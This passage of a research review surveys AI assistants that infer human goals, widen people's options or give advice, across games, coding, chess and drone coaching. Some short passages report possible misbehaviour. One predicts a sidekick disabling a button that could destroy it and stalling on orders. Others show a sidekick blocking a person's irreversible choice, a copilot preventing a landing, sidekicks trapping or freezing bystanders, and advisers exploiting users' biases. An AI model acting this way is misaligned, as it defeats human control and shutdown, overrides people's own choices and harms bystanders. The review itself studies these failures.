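The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with doors, keys and gems, and on 25 tasks in a simulated home. In one puzzle, the human asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. In one household task, the human puts out three plates and asks for forks and knives without saying how many.

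| Method | Belief in true goal, puzzles | Belief in true goal, home | Precision of help, puzzles | Precision of help, home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Literal reading of the instruction | | | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | | 0.39 | |
| People | 0.67 | | 0.83 | |

Precision is the share of the chosen forms of help that were correct. The literal reader shown for the puzzles is the better of two versions. The human figures come from 100 people who each judged 15 puzzles. No method could have reached 1.00 for belief in the true goal, because some puzzles fitted several goals equally well. Plans from the other methods took 26% to 68% more steps than those from CLIPS.

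These results favour combining the two kinds of evidence, but the simulated human followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes. GPT-4V, an early model that could process images, saw only the last frame of each puzzle, so its score is a poor guide to how current models would perform. CLIPS also applies pragmatic reasoning only to words. Its modelled human never chooses an action in order to teach, so in a silent version of the block game it would have the same upper limit on performance as R1.

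*SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to speech that is hard to make out. If a recording could be "tomato" or "potato" and the human is making a salad, the sidekick fetches a tomato. It works out the human's likely goal only when the transcript is unclear. In simulated household tasks with background noise, accents and mispronunciations, the sidekick identified the right job 74% of the time. A system using only the transcript scored 64%, Gemini Pro scored 70% with the same information as the human participants, and the participants scored 80%.

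*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that has no fixed list of goals. A language model proposes dishes that fit both the person's request, such as something sweet and healthy, and their actions so far. In 967 simulated meals, the robot caused an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps, compared with 11 to 13 for methods that used only words or only actions. Its best guess at the dish was right 57.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the best rival method's (56.7%). Accuracy rose to 75% when the robot could also ask questions, which it did about twice per meal. Some of the reduction in unnecessary steps probably came from better planning, since the methods that used only words didn't look ahead.

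Speakers can also be unclear even when they know what the listener should build. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had small language models play a builder and three directors, who could only give instructions. Although every player could see the whole plan, the teams completed only an additional 10 to 16 percentage points of a Lego structure in 20 turns. A lone builder with the plan completed an additional 62 to 64. This gap overstates how much communicating slowed the teams, because the lone builder also received a list of correct moves at each step.

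### What if the human isn't teaching?

A sidekick's designers may not know whether people will teach it, so Milli and Dragan asked which wrong assumption does more harm. They proved that in any game with a shared reward, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. Pragmatic sidekick, pedagogic human
2. Literal sidekick, pedagogic human
3. Literal sidekick, literal human
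4. Pragmatic sidekick, literal human

The ranking follows from the definitions. The pragmatic sidekick is the best response to a pedagogic human, so the first pair ranks above the second. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal sidekick as a literal human does, so the second pair ranks above the third. The literal sidekick is the best response to a literal human, so the third pair ranks above the fourth. It is therefore at least as harmful for a sidekick to assume that a literal human is teaching as to overlook a pedagogic human's teaching.

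The block game shows how this happens. Suppose that people really do want the T a quarter of the time, as the sidekick believes. The chances of building the right shape are then:

| Sidekick | Human acts as if alone | Human signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic | 62.5% | 100% |

The literal sidekick always ends up with an L. The pragmatic sidekick builds the right shape for anyone who signals. But literal humans who want the L start with a side block half the time, and the pragmatic sidekick mistakes this for a request for the T. It does better than the literal sidekick if more than a third of people signal.

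Milli and Dragan also tested their result on routes that 60 people had taken through small grids in an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Reaching the end earned 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others knew that another person would see their route before walking through a different grid, and that they would also receive that person's points. The second group, the teachers, more often visited several safe colours or walked in loops to show that a colour was safe.

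Two programs, one literal and one pragmatic, then had to work out from the routes which colours were safe. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic program did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal program did with people who were. Surprisingly, even with people who were teaching, the pragmatic program was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though the difference wasn't significant.

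One reason is that some people who were supposed to teach didn't do so in the way the model assumed. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the teachers, and the literal model for 89.7% of the others. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic program's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still better than the literal program's, so other differences between real teachers and the model must have mattered too. Giving the pragmatic program a model that predicted people's routes better didn't help. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better for predicting actions and still be worse for inferring goals.

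*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a pragmatic sidekick responds more to the human's actions even when its model of the human is wrong, which gives the human more control. This is true in the block game, where nobody who wants a T can get one from the literal sidekick when b = 0.25, but anyone can get either shape from the pragmatic sidekick by learning which block to place first. Responsiveness also protects against a wrong starting belief. If people wanted the T half the time, the literal sidekick would build the right shape 50% of the time, and the pragmatic one would do so 75% of the time even if nobody signalled.

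However, a sidekick that responds more to signals also responds more to actions that weren't meant as signals. The human evidence supports Milli and Dragan's claim that assuming a literal human is safer when designers don't know how people will behave. The reply establishes that people could have more control, but nobody has shown that they would use it. Participants in the grid experiment prepared a demonstration for someone to see later, so they couldn't adjust to the learner's reactions. People who play repeatedly with a pragmatic sidekick might learn its convention, and a trial of the block game with real players could test this.

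### Learning how far to trust a partner's hints

A sidekick could learn how much to infer from what each person does or says, instead of making one assumption about everybody. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models do this when following instructions. Their building game has two speakers who sometimes leave out the colour or number of blocks. One speaker omits a detail only when it is the same as in the previous structure. With the other, assuming the detail is unchanged is wrong in 8 cases out of 12. The builder gains 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for an incorrect one, and loses 5 for asking a question. Once it has learned how each speaker behaves, it should therefore assume the detail is unchanged with the first and ask the second.

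GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all models from 2025, made the natural guess 89% to 98% of the time with the reliable speaker. In a version of the game without questions, all three were less confident with the unreliable speaker, although Claude's ratings barely changed. But when they could ask questions, this difference hardly affected how many they asked. Gemini asked each speaker about 12 questions, Claude asked the reliable speaker 8.5 and the unreliable one 9.5, and GPT-5.1 asked almost none of either. People did ask the unreliable speaker more often. Those who asked any questions did so on 27.5% of trials with the reliable speaker and 37.1% with the unreliable one, even though nobody answered them.

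## Sidekicks that widen the human's options without inferring a goal

A sidekick that infers the wrong goal can do harm. In the block game, the pragmatic sidekick finishes a T for someone who wanted an L but happened to start at the side. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes a sidekick that tries to increase the human's ability to bring about any outcome they might want, without inferring which one it is. For example, if heavy objects block a hallway, the sidekick clears a path for the person to walk through without working out where they are going.

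### Measuring options in bits

The sidekick needs a number to increase. Du and colleagues use empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the maximum mutual information between the human's next n actions and the state that results:

E(s) = max I(a₁, …, aₙ ; sₙ | s).

Here s is the current state, sₙ is the state n steps later, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over sequences of n actions. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about sₙ.

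Suppose crates box a person in, leaving two cells within reach, and any given sequence of moves always leads to the same cell. The mutual information between the person's moves and their final cell is highest when they are equally likely to end up in either cell, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the sidekick moves a crate and eight cells come within reach, the maximum rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Moving another crate adds nothing if it only opens a second route to the same eight cells. If the floor were so slippery that every walk ended in a random cell, the person could land in any of the eight, but the mutual information would be 0 bits because their moves would not affect where they ended up.

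### When a wrong guess blocks the way

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where a simulated human walks towards a goal that the sidekick can't see. The human can't shift the blocks in the grid, but the sidekick can. For comparison, other sidekicks inferred the goal from a list of candidates. These are the results when the human started in the centre with a block on every side:

| Sidekick | Human reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
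|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers it, with every space a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

In the failed trials, the sidekick was wrong or unsure about the human's goal and put a block on top of it. The human walked up to the block and waited, which gave the sidekick no new moves to learn from, and both stayed stuck until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. A sidekick that increases empowerment would move the block, because that gives the human another space to enter.

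The comparison is a little unfair to goal inference. A person who stops beside a block probably wants something underneath it, and a sidekick with a better model of the human could use that clue. Goal inference can also work with a huge number of possible goals, as the Minecraft builder shows. When the list of goals was short and correct, inferring the goal took little more than half as many steps as increasing empowerment.

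The trial with real people in *AvE* used shared control, so it isn't evidence about a sidekick in the strict sense. Twenty people tried to land the spacecraft in Lunar Lander with a copilot program that could replace their commands with its own. The researchers trained two copilots, neither of which could see the landing site. Only one received a bonus for reaching states from which random commands led to widely scattered positions, a rough substitute for empowerment, which would have taken too long to calculate. People landed 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001). The copilot trained with the bonus helped mainly by slowing and steadying the craft, which sometimes reduced the player's sideways control.

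### Learning the measure from experience

Simulating random futures works badly once there are many objects to move. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the simulations with a quantity that neural networks can learn from play. They call it effective empowerment. It uses the actions that the human actually tends to take, instead of searching for the most informative spread of actions:

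I = average of log₂ [ Pr(s⁺ | s, a) ÷ Pr(s⁺ | s) ],

where a is the human's current action and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. If turning left makes a person four times as likely to end up in the kitchen as they were before they chose, then a visit to the kitchen after a left turn counts for 2 bits.

The networks learn this ratio by distinguishing real pairs from false ones. A real pair is a situation and a state that later followed from it, and a false pair combines a situation with a state from somewhere else. One network takes the human's action as an input and another doesn't. The difference between their scores estimates the logarithm of the ratio, and this estimate is the sidekick's reward. The method doesn't need a list of goals or a model of the human's reasoning, but the sidekick must be able to observe what the human does.

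Myers and colleagues also proved that if the sidekick looks far enough ahead, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the human's average reward. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of average reward. Because the average covers every goal the human might have, with rewards spread evenly over all possible states, the theorem guarantees nothing for a particular person with an unusual goal. It also assumes that the human is Boltzmann-rational.

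With two blocks in the grid, the new method ended up about as good as AvE, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks it did much better, while AvE did worse than a sidekick that moved at random. The researchers then tried Overcooked, with a cloned human as the partner:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
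| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat both rivals in all three kitchens, but neither rival clearly beat random moves in any of them. The comparison did not include the sidekicks that other researchers had trained with varied partners, and no people took part. In one game on Coordination Ring, the sidekick waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. This gave the human's choice more effect, but it probably wasn't the quickest way to make soup.

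### Coding suggestions that stop at a decision

A person whose next action is certain has no effective empowerment, even if many options are open, because an observer learns nothing new from the action. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to build a coding sidekick. Programmers exercise little control over a program when they type routine, predictable code, so the sidekick should write that code and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

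To train the sidekick, the researchers cut finished programs at random points. A language model that couldn't see the programming problem estimated the probability of the text after each cut. The training example was the longest stretch of text after the cut whose total probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the next four words had probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product would be 0.77 after three words and 0.23 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the sidekick would learn to suggest three words and stop. The method needs no ratings from users, but it is only loosely tied to empowerment, because the unpredictability of the next action sets just an upper limit on effective empowerment.

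Ellis and colleagues first tested the sidekick with a simulated programmer, the language model Gemma-3-27B, which could accept or reject each suggestion and then add its own code. With a small sidekick based on Llama-3.1-8B, the pair solved 17.6% of 554 competition problems, compared with 7.0% for the best of the other versions of that sidekick. They report no score for the simulated programmer working alone, so the results show how the sidekicks compare with each other but not whether any of them helped.

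Eighteen people then worked on a programming problem alone and with each of two sidekicks, without knowing which sidekick was which. One was the trained Llama model, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to short suggestions.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
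| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were all statistically significant. People also tended to find the trained sidekick's suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.24). The results fit the idea that a sidekick should leave decisions to the human, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people like fewer and shorter interruptions. The study also used a looser threshold than the simulated tests, since a suggestion could qualify as a training example with a total probability of about 6%, compared with 80% in those tests. The study doesn't report whether people solved more problems or finished sooner with either sidekick.

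### When people want fewer options

Many worthwhile choices close off others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. People would not want a sidekick to discourage the couple from having a child.

The formula can produce this behaviour even when the sidekick is working perfectly. Suppose someone can reach eight places and wants to move to an island cottage with two rooms and no way back. If the sidekick opens the gate to the ferry, the person briefly has nine options, worth 3.17 bits, and then only the two rooms, worth 1 bit. Over ten steps, opening the gate yields 3.17 + 9 × 1 = 12.2 bits and keeping it shut yields 10 × 3 = 30, so the sidekick scores higher by keeping the person from the cottage. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight with the spacecraft, the copilot similarly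 kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure based on what people can achieve. For each goal g that a human might have, the sidekick estimates C(g), the chance that this human would attain it, mistakes included, with a discount for delay. The human's power is then

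log₂ Σ C(g)², summed over every possible goal.

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. In a small grid, a sidekick with this objective fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the human's way in all five training runs, without guessing where the human was going.

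The measure also falls when the human has too many options. If a Boltzmann-rational human has a constant of 2, and values the option they want at 1 and the others at 0, then with two options they pick the one they want 88% of the time and have 0.63 bits of power. With six options, they pick it 60% of the time and have 1.09 bits, and with twenty, they pick it 28% of the time and have 0.65 bits. The sidekick would therefore offer about six. A sidekick that maximised the original form of empowerment would offer as many as it could, because that measure doesn't account for the human's mistakes.

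*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) also addresses delay. Its sidekick may ask the human to confirm an order, but it eventually obeys, because a human whose orders never take effect can't attain the goals behind them. If the human errs 10% of the time and each step of delay causes a 1% loss, obeying immediately gives a C of 0.89. One confirmation raises it to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly. This answers the objection only in part, because the calculation assumes that the sidekick considers only the human's current power, whereas the sidekick at the ferry gate tried to preserve future options. If later power also counts, the sidekick again has a reason to stall, and the designers have to decide how much weight to give later power.

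### Helping one person at another's expense

The settings so far have had only one human to help. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their 5 × 5 grids, a user and a bystander each walk to goals that keep moving, while a sidekick that serves only the user moves boxes. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and counted how often the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with a sidekick that acted at random.

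| What the sidekick can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The sidekicks harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the game. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner by a box, since the user never needed to go there. A sidekick that could freeze people repeatedly stopped the bystander from moving when the user was nearby.

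These results count against sidekicks that serve one person, whichever objective they have. The sidekick that pursued the user's goal did more harm than the empowerment sidekick, and the gap was significant at the two highest levels of ability. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing sidekick treated the bystander as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so freezing them gained less. Harm was measured against a random sidekick, which sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so a sidekick that did nothing could count as harmful. The users and bystanders were all programs that never adapted to the sidekick.

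One remedy is to have the sidekick maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original sidekick had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Weighting the two people equally is also hard to justify when the sidekick belongs to one of them, and the sidekick would have to know what every bystander can do.

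Heitzig and Potham's answer is to give more weight to those with less power. Their total for a group is

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power), summed over every person,

where ξ sets how strongly the sidekick avoids inequality. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the sidekick takes away one person's last choice between two options, that person's term rises to 1, and no gain for the other can bring the sum back down to 1. The protection weakens in a crowd, however, because small gains for many people can outweigh the loss. To protect one person's last choice against the gains of 1,000 others who also start with 1 bit, ξ would have to be about 10.

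This objective has its own drawback. Heitzig and Potham predict that the sidekick would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It would normally leave a pause button working, unless it expected people to press the button too often or to suffer too much while it was paused.

Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, as do Heitzig and Potham, but neither paper tests the combination. A sidekick could start by keeping the human's options open and give more weight to particular goals as the evidence for them grows. If the human then got stuck beside a misplaced block, the sidekick could go back to widening their options. The combination would recover some of the speed lost in the first grid and give the sidekick a reason to open the ferry gate once the human had made clear that they wanted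 to leave.

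## Advisers in chess, planning and skill training: influence through advice alone

In hand-and-brain chess, two teammates choose each move together. One, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other, the hand, decides which knight to move and where. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, made a strong chess engine the brain and a much weaker player the hand. The hand must move the type of piece the brain names, so the engine has a little more power than an adviser, but it never makes a move itself.

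An ordinary engine looks for the move that is best if strong play follows. That is a poor guide for a brain, because the hand may not find the move. Hamade and colleagues built an engine called the expector, which names the piece type p with the highest value of

Σ Pr(m | p) · w(m), summed over the main moves m with that type of piece.

Here Pr(m | p) is the chance that the hand plays m after hearing p, and w(m) is the team's chance of winning after m, according to a strong engine. In an invented position, the choice is between a knight and a rook:

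| Piece named | Chance of winning after its best move | Chance that the hand finds that move | Chance of winning after its other moves | Expected chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 80% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Rook | 65% | 70% | 55% | 62% |

The best move is a knight move, but the brain should name the rook. Naming the knight would be better only if the hand found the best knight move more than 55% of the time. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has described making similar compromises when playing as the brain for a weaker partner.

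Hamade and colleagues also used a tag-team game, in which a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak teammate plays it. The teammates cannot consult each other, so the strong player influences the weak one only through the positions it leaves for its partner. The tag-team expector looks two moves ahead, to the opponents' reply and its own team's next move, and averages over the four combinations of strong and weak players who might make them.

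Two other engines, Tree and Attuned, take the partner into account. Tree uses only a model of the weak player to search through future moves. Attuned started as a copy of Leela, a superhuman engine, and trained further on games between teams that each paired Leela with a weak player.

### Better partners, worse players

The weak player was Maia, an engine that imitates human moves. Hamade and colleagues mostly used the version trained on games by players rated around 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess. Each new engine and its Maia partner played against a team of Leela and an identical Maia. A draw counts as half a win, so a score of 50% means the teams were equally good.

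| Engine in the strong player's place | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three engines were better partners than Leela, though Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. A second Maia did very badly in the same role, so being weaker than Leela and more like the partner wasn't enough.

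Much of the advantage came from causing the other team's weak player to make mistakes. A version of the tag-team expector that considered only the opponents' next move scored 62.5%, while one that concentrated on helping its own partner scored 57%. In hand and brain, Tree's partner played slightly worse moves than it would have chosen alone, and the team gained from its opponents' mistakes. Only the expector improved its own hand's moves, by about 0.3 percentage points of winning chance per move. A sidekick might help less than the headline scores suggest when its human has no equally fallible opponent to exploit.

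Even a brain that ignores its partner's limits can help. But Maia did worse with a poor brain than with none. Against Leela and Maia, it scored 27.5% with a second Maia as its brain and 40% without a brain.

The engines also needed a good model of their partner. With a Maia that imitates players rated 1900, the hand-and-brain expector designed for the 1100 version fell to 45.5% and Attuned to 37.5%. Engines designed for the stronger partner still won with the weaker one. Hamade and colleagues suspect that engines designed for weak players take more risks to set traps, which stronger players don't fall for. A tag-team expector with only a generic model of players at its partner's level won significantly more than half its points with 18 of 23 partners that each imitated an individual person. But it lost with a weakened conventional engine of about the same strength as Maia, so matching the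 partner's skill is not enough if the partner makes different kinds of mistakes.

### Chess trials with people

No people played in those games. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 club players play hand and brain with Maia, choosing their role on every turn. Maia had no special training as a partner, so the study doesn't test the new engines, but it shows how people interpret a one-word hint. Some chose to be the hand when they had too many options and wanted Maia to narrow them down. One wondered whether there was a deeper reason for the piece Maia had named. Another became convinced that Maia was playing badly on purpose. The players' average trust in Maia was 3 on a scale from 0 to 6.

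Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, came closer to testing the expector's principle on people. Their program picks the move with the best expected result if a player of the human's rating continues the game. Twenty people each played 30 games, each starting just after this program's move, a move by the top engine Stockfish, or an ordinary human move. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the program's move than after either alternative (p < 0.001). The program's lead over Stockfish was more than 35 percentage points at the lowest ratings, but there was no difference at the highest.

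These gaps are much larger than a player would see in normal games, because the researchers chose positions where they expected the program's move to win at least 20 percentage points more often. In simulated games from random positions, its lead over Stockfish was just over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for those rated 2400. The lead disappeared when the program stepped in often, because the human then played less of the game and made fewer mistakes to plan for. The program's move was also already on the board, so players could not turn it down.

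### Advice that the human can refuse

The adviser in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by De Peuter and Kaski, can only make suggestions, and it knows neither the human's goal θ nor the human's biases, which can be written φ. If it gives advice m in state s, the probability of reaching state s′ is

T(s, m, s′) = Σ Pr(a | s, m, θ, φ) · Pr(s′ | s, a), summed over every action a that the human might take.

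De Peuter and Kaski model the first factor, the human's choice, in two stages. The human first picks an action in the usual Boltzmann-rational way, then compares it with the suggestion and switches with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much better the suggestion looks to the human and β is how reliably the human makes this comparison. If β is 2, the human accepts a suggestion that looks better by 1 about 88% of the time, and one that looks worse by 1 about 12% of the time. A biased human can misjudge d and so reject good advice.

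A refusal can therefore reflect either the human's preferences or a bias. Suppose a sidekick helping to plan a day trip suggests a distant museum, and the human says no. The human may dislike museums, or may have an anchoring bias, which in this model means refusing to consider anything more than 500 metres from the current route. Suppose each is 50% likely beforehand, and that without the bias a museum lover would refuse 10% of the time and anyone else 90%. A sidekick that ignores the possibility of bias lowers its estimate of the chance that the human likes museums from 50% to 10%. One that allows for bias lowers that estimate only to 37%, and raises its estimate of the chance of bias from 50% to 67%. It could then suggest a museum close to the route to find out which explanation is right.

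The sidekick chooses its advice with a tree search much like POMCoP's, except that each simulated game starts with a possible set of biases as well as a possible goal.

De Peuter and Kaski tested the sidekick on two tasks with simulated humans. In the first, the human chose from 100 sights for a day trip, and about half of the humans had the anchoring bias. The alternatives either worked out the human's preferences first and then took over the planning, or did the planning themselves and sometimes handed back control. Advice produced significantly better trips than all of them once the human had taken 18 or more actions. A hybrid that could also change the plan directly was ahead from 8 actions onwards. In the second task, the human decided how much of three products to make over 50 rounds, and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand:

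| Help with the inventory | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Mostly acts itself, sometimes hands back control | 163.1 |
| Watches for 10 rounds, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Advises and sometimes acts | 175.0 |
| Advises only | 185.5 |
| Takes over, knowing the true goal | 187.6 |

Advice worked almost as well as a program that knew the human's goal from the start, but it required more effort because the human still had to make every decision. When the human could take only a few actions, letting a program take over without learning anything about the goal worked better.

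De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the benefit to the human's ability to filter out the sidekick's mistakes, since a bad suggestion, unlike a bad direct action, does no harm if the human ignores it. But the simulated humans followed the same kind of model that the sidekick used to predict them, and they were good at spotting bad advice, which real people may not be. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that a sidekick with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them.

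*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) studies a simpler kind of independence, in which people follow recommendations only some of the time and otherwise do what they did before. In an invented example, plan A is worth 10 if the person also follows the next recommendation and nothing if they don't, while plan B is worth 7 either way. Plan A is better for someone who always follows advice, but it is worth only 6 on average for someone who follows it 60% of the time, so the sidekick should recommend B to that person. The expector names the rook for much the same reason.

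### Coaching for skill without help

A sidekick can also aim to make itself unnecessary. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a coach that teaches people to fly a racing drone through gates in a simulator. The coach blends its own commands with the learner's and can override them, so it isn't strictly a sidekick, but an adviser could have the same objective.

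A program that helps with the flying normally earns reward for how well the drone flies now. This coach's objective is what Wang and colleagues call the value of independence, which is the total reward that the learner could expect from this moment on if the coach stopped helping:

E[ Σ γ^t · r_t ], with the coach's help set to zero at every step.

Suppose a learner flying alone passes 50% of the gates. With full help, the learner passes 95% today but still only 50% alone tomorrow. With lighter help, the learner passes 70% today and 65% alone tomorrow. Full help is better under the usual objective, but lighter help is better under the coach's.

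Wang and colleagues give the learner and the coach different rewards because the learner cares about today's flight and the coach about later ones. Planning for two players with different rewards is usually too hard, so they treat the learner as part of the coach's environment, as most designers of sidekicks do. Their simulated learners become more accurate as their skill improves. Beginners learn most from success, while more skilled learners learn more from failure. Calculating the value of independence directly would take a lot of computation, so the coach trains on the change in the simulated learner's skill.

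The difference in rewards may matter less than it seems. People who sign up for flying lessons want to fly well alone, so a shared reward that counted future flights could describe their goal just as well. The rewards do conflict when someone only wants to get through the gates today.

Thirty-three people flew two laps alone, 15 laps with one of three coaches and then two more alone. They controlled only the steering.

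| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Aims for later skill | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Reduces its help on a fixed schedule | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Corrects the learner as little as possible | −6.2% (p = 0.62) | −1.11 (p = 0.38) |

Only the first coach's learners improved significantly on both measures. But when Wang and colleagues compared the coaches directly, none of the differences was significant (p between 0.09 and 0.16), which is unsurprising with 11 people per group. Nobody practised without a coach, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of practice. The final laps came at the end of the same trial, too soon to show whether the skill lasted. All three coaches gave the same spoken and visual guidance, so any differences between them came from the blended controls rather than the advice.

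### When advice beats both the human and the AI

If an adviser is better at the task than the person it advises, it may be simpler to let it do the task alone. But the person may want to play chess or learn a skill, the law may require a human to make the decision, or, as in De Peuter and Kaski's tasks, only the human may know the goal. Without such a reason, the team should do better than either the human or the AI alone.

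Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, comparing human-AI teams with humans alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, teams beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two. When the human was stronger than the AI, the team beat the human by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54.

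In one of the studies, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In the same study, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Simple algebra shows why it is so hard to improve on a strong AI. Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its mistakes that the human corrects, and r the share of its correct answers that the human changes to wrong ones. The team's accuracy is

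p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c,

which is higher than p only if c ÷ r is greater than p ÷ (1 − p). With an AI that is right 73% of the time, the human's rate of correcting mistakes must be at least 2.7 times the rate of spoiling correct answers. At 95% accuracy, it must be 19 times as high.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human and the AI. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this is only a correlation. The researchers' own checks of the agents' work were small.

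According to the review *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), former world chess champion Garry Kasparov argued that players who were good at managing several chess engines could make up for being weaker players themselves. The review adds that the basis of this advantage changed as engines became much stronger.

### Too much trust and too little

People can fail to improve on an AI by following its bad advice or by rejecting its good advice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that following bad advice was more common. They compared people against GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, on questions that involved knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time. Letting people answer when the model was less confident raised accuracy only to 69.3%, partly because people got few questions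 right that the model got wrong.

On the questions where the model was least confident, people scored 28.4% alone. When they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, they scored 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were right, but did not rise significantly where the suggestions were wrong. The advice mostly moved people towards the model's answers and did little to help them catch its mistakes.

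*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also cites a systematic review that found too little trust to be a more common problem than too much, and a study in which judges ignored helpful recommendations about bail. But counting how often people follow advice can underestimate its effect. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues gave players of the strategy game Diplomacy suggestions from CICERO, a program that plays it at a superhuman level. Reading the advice could help players even when they didn't follow it.

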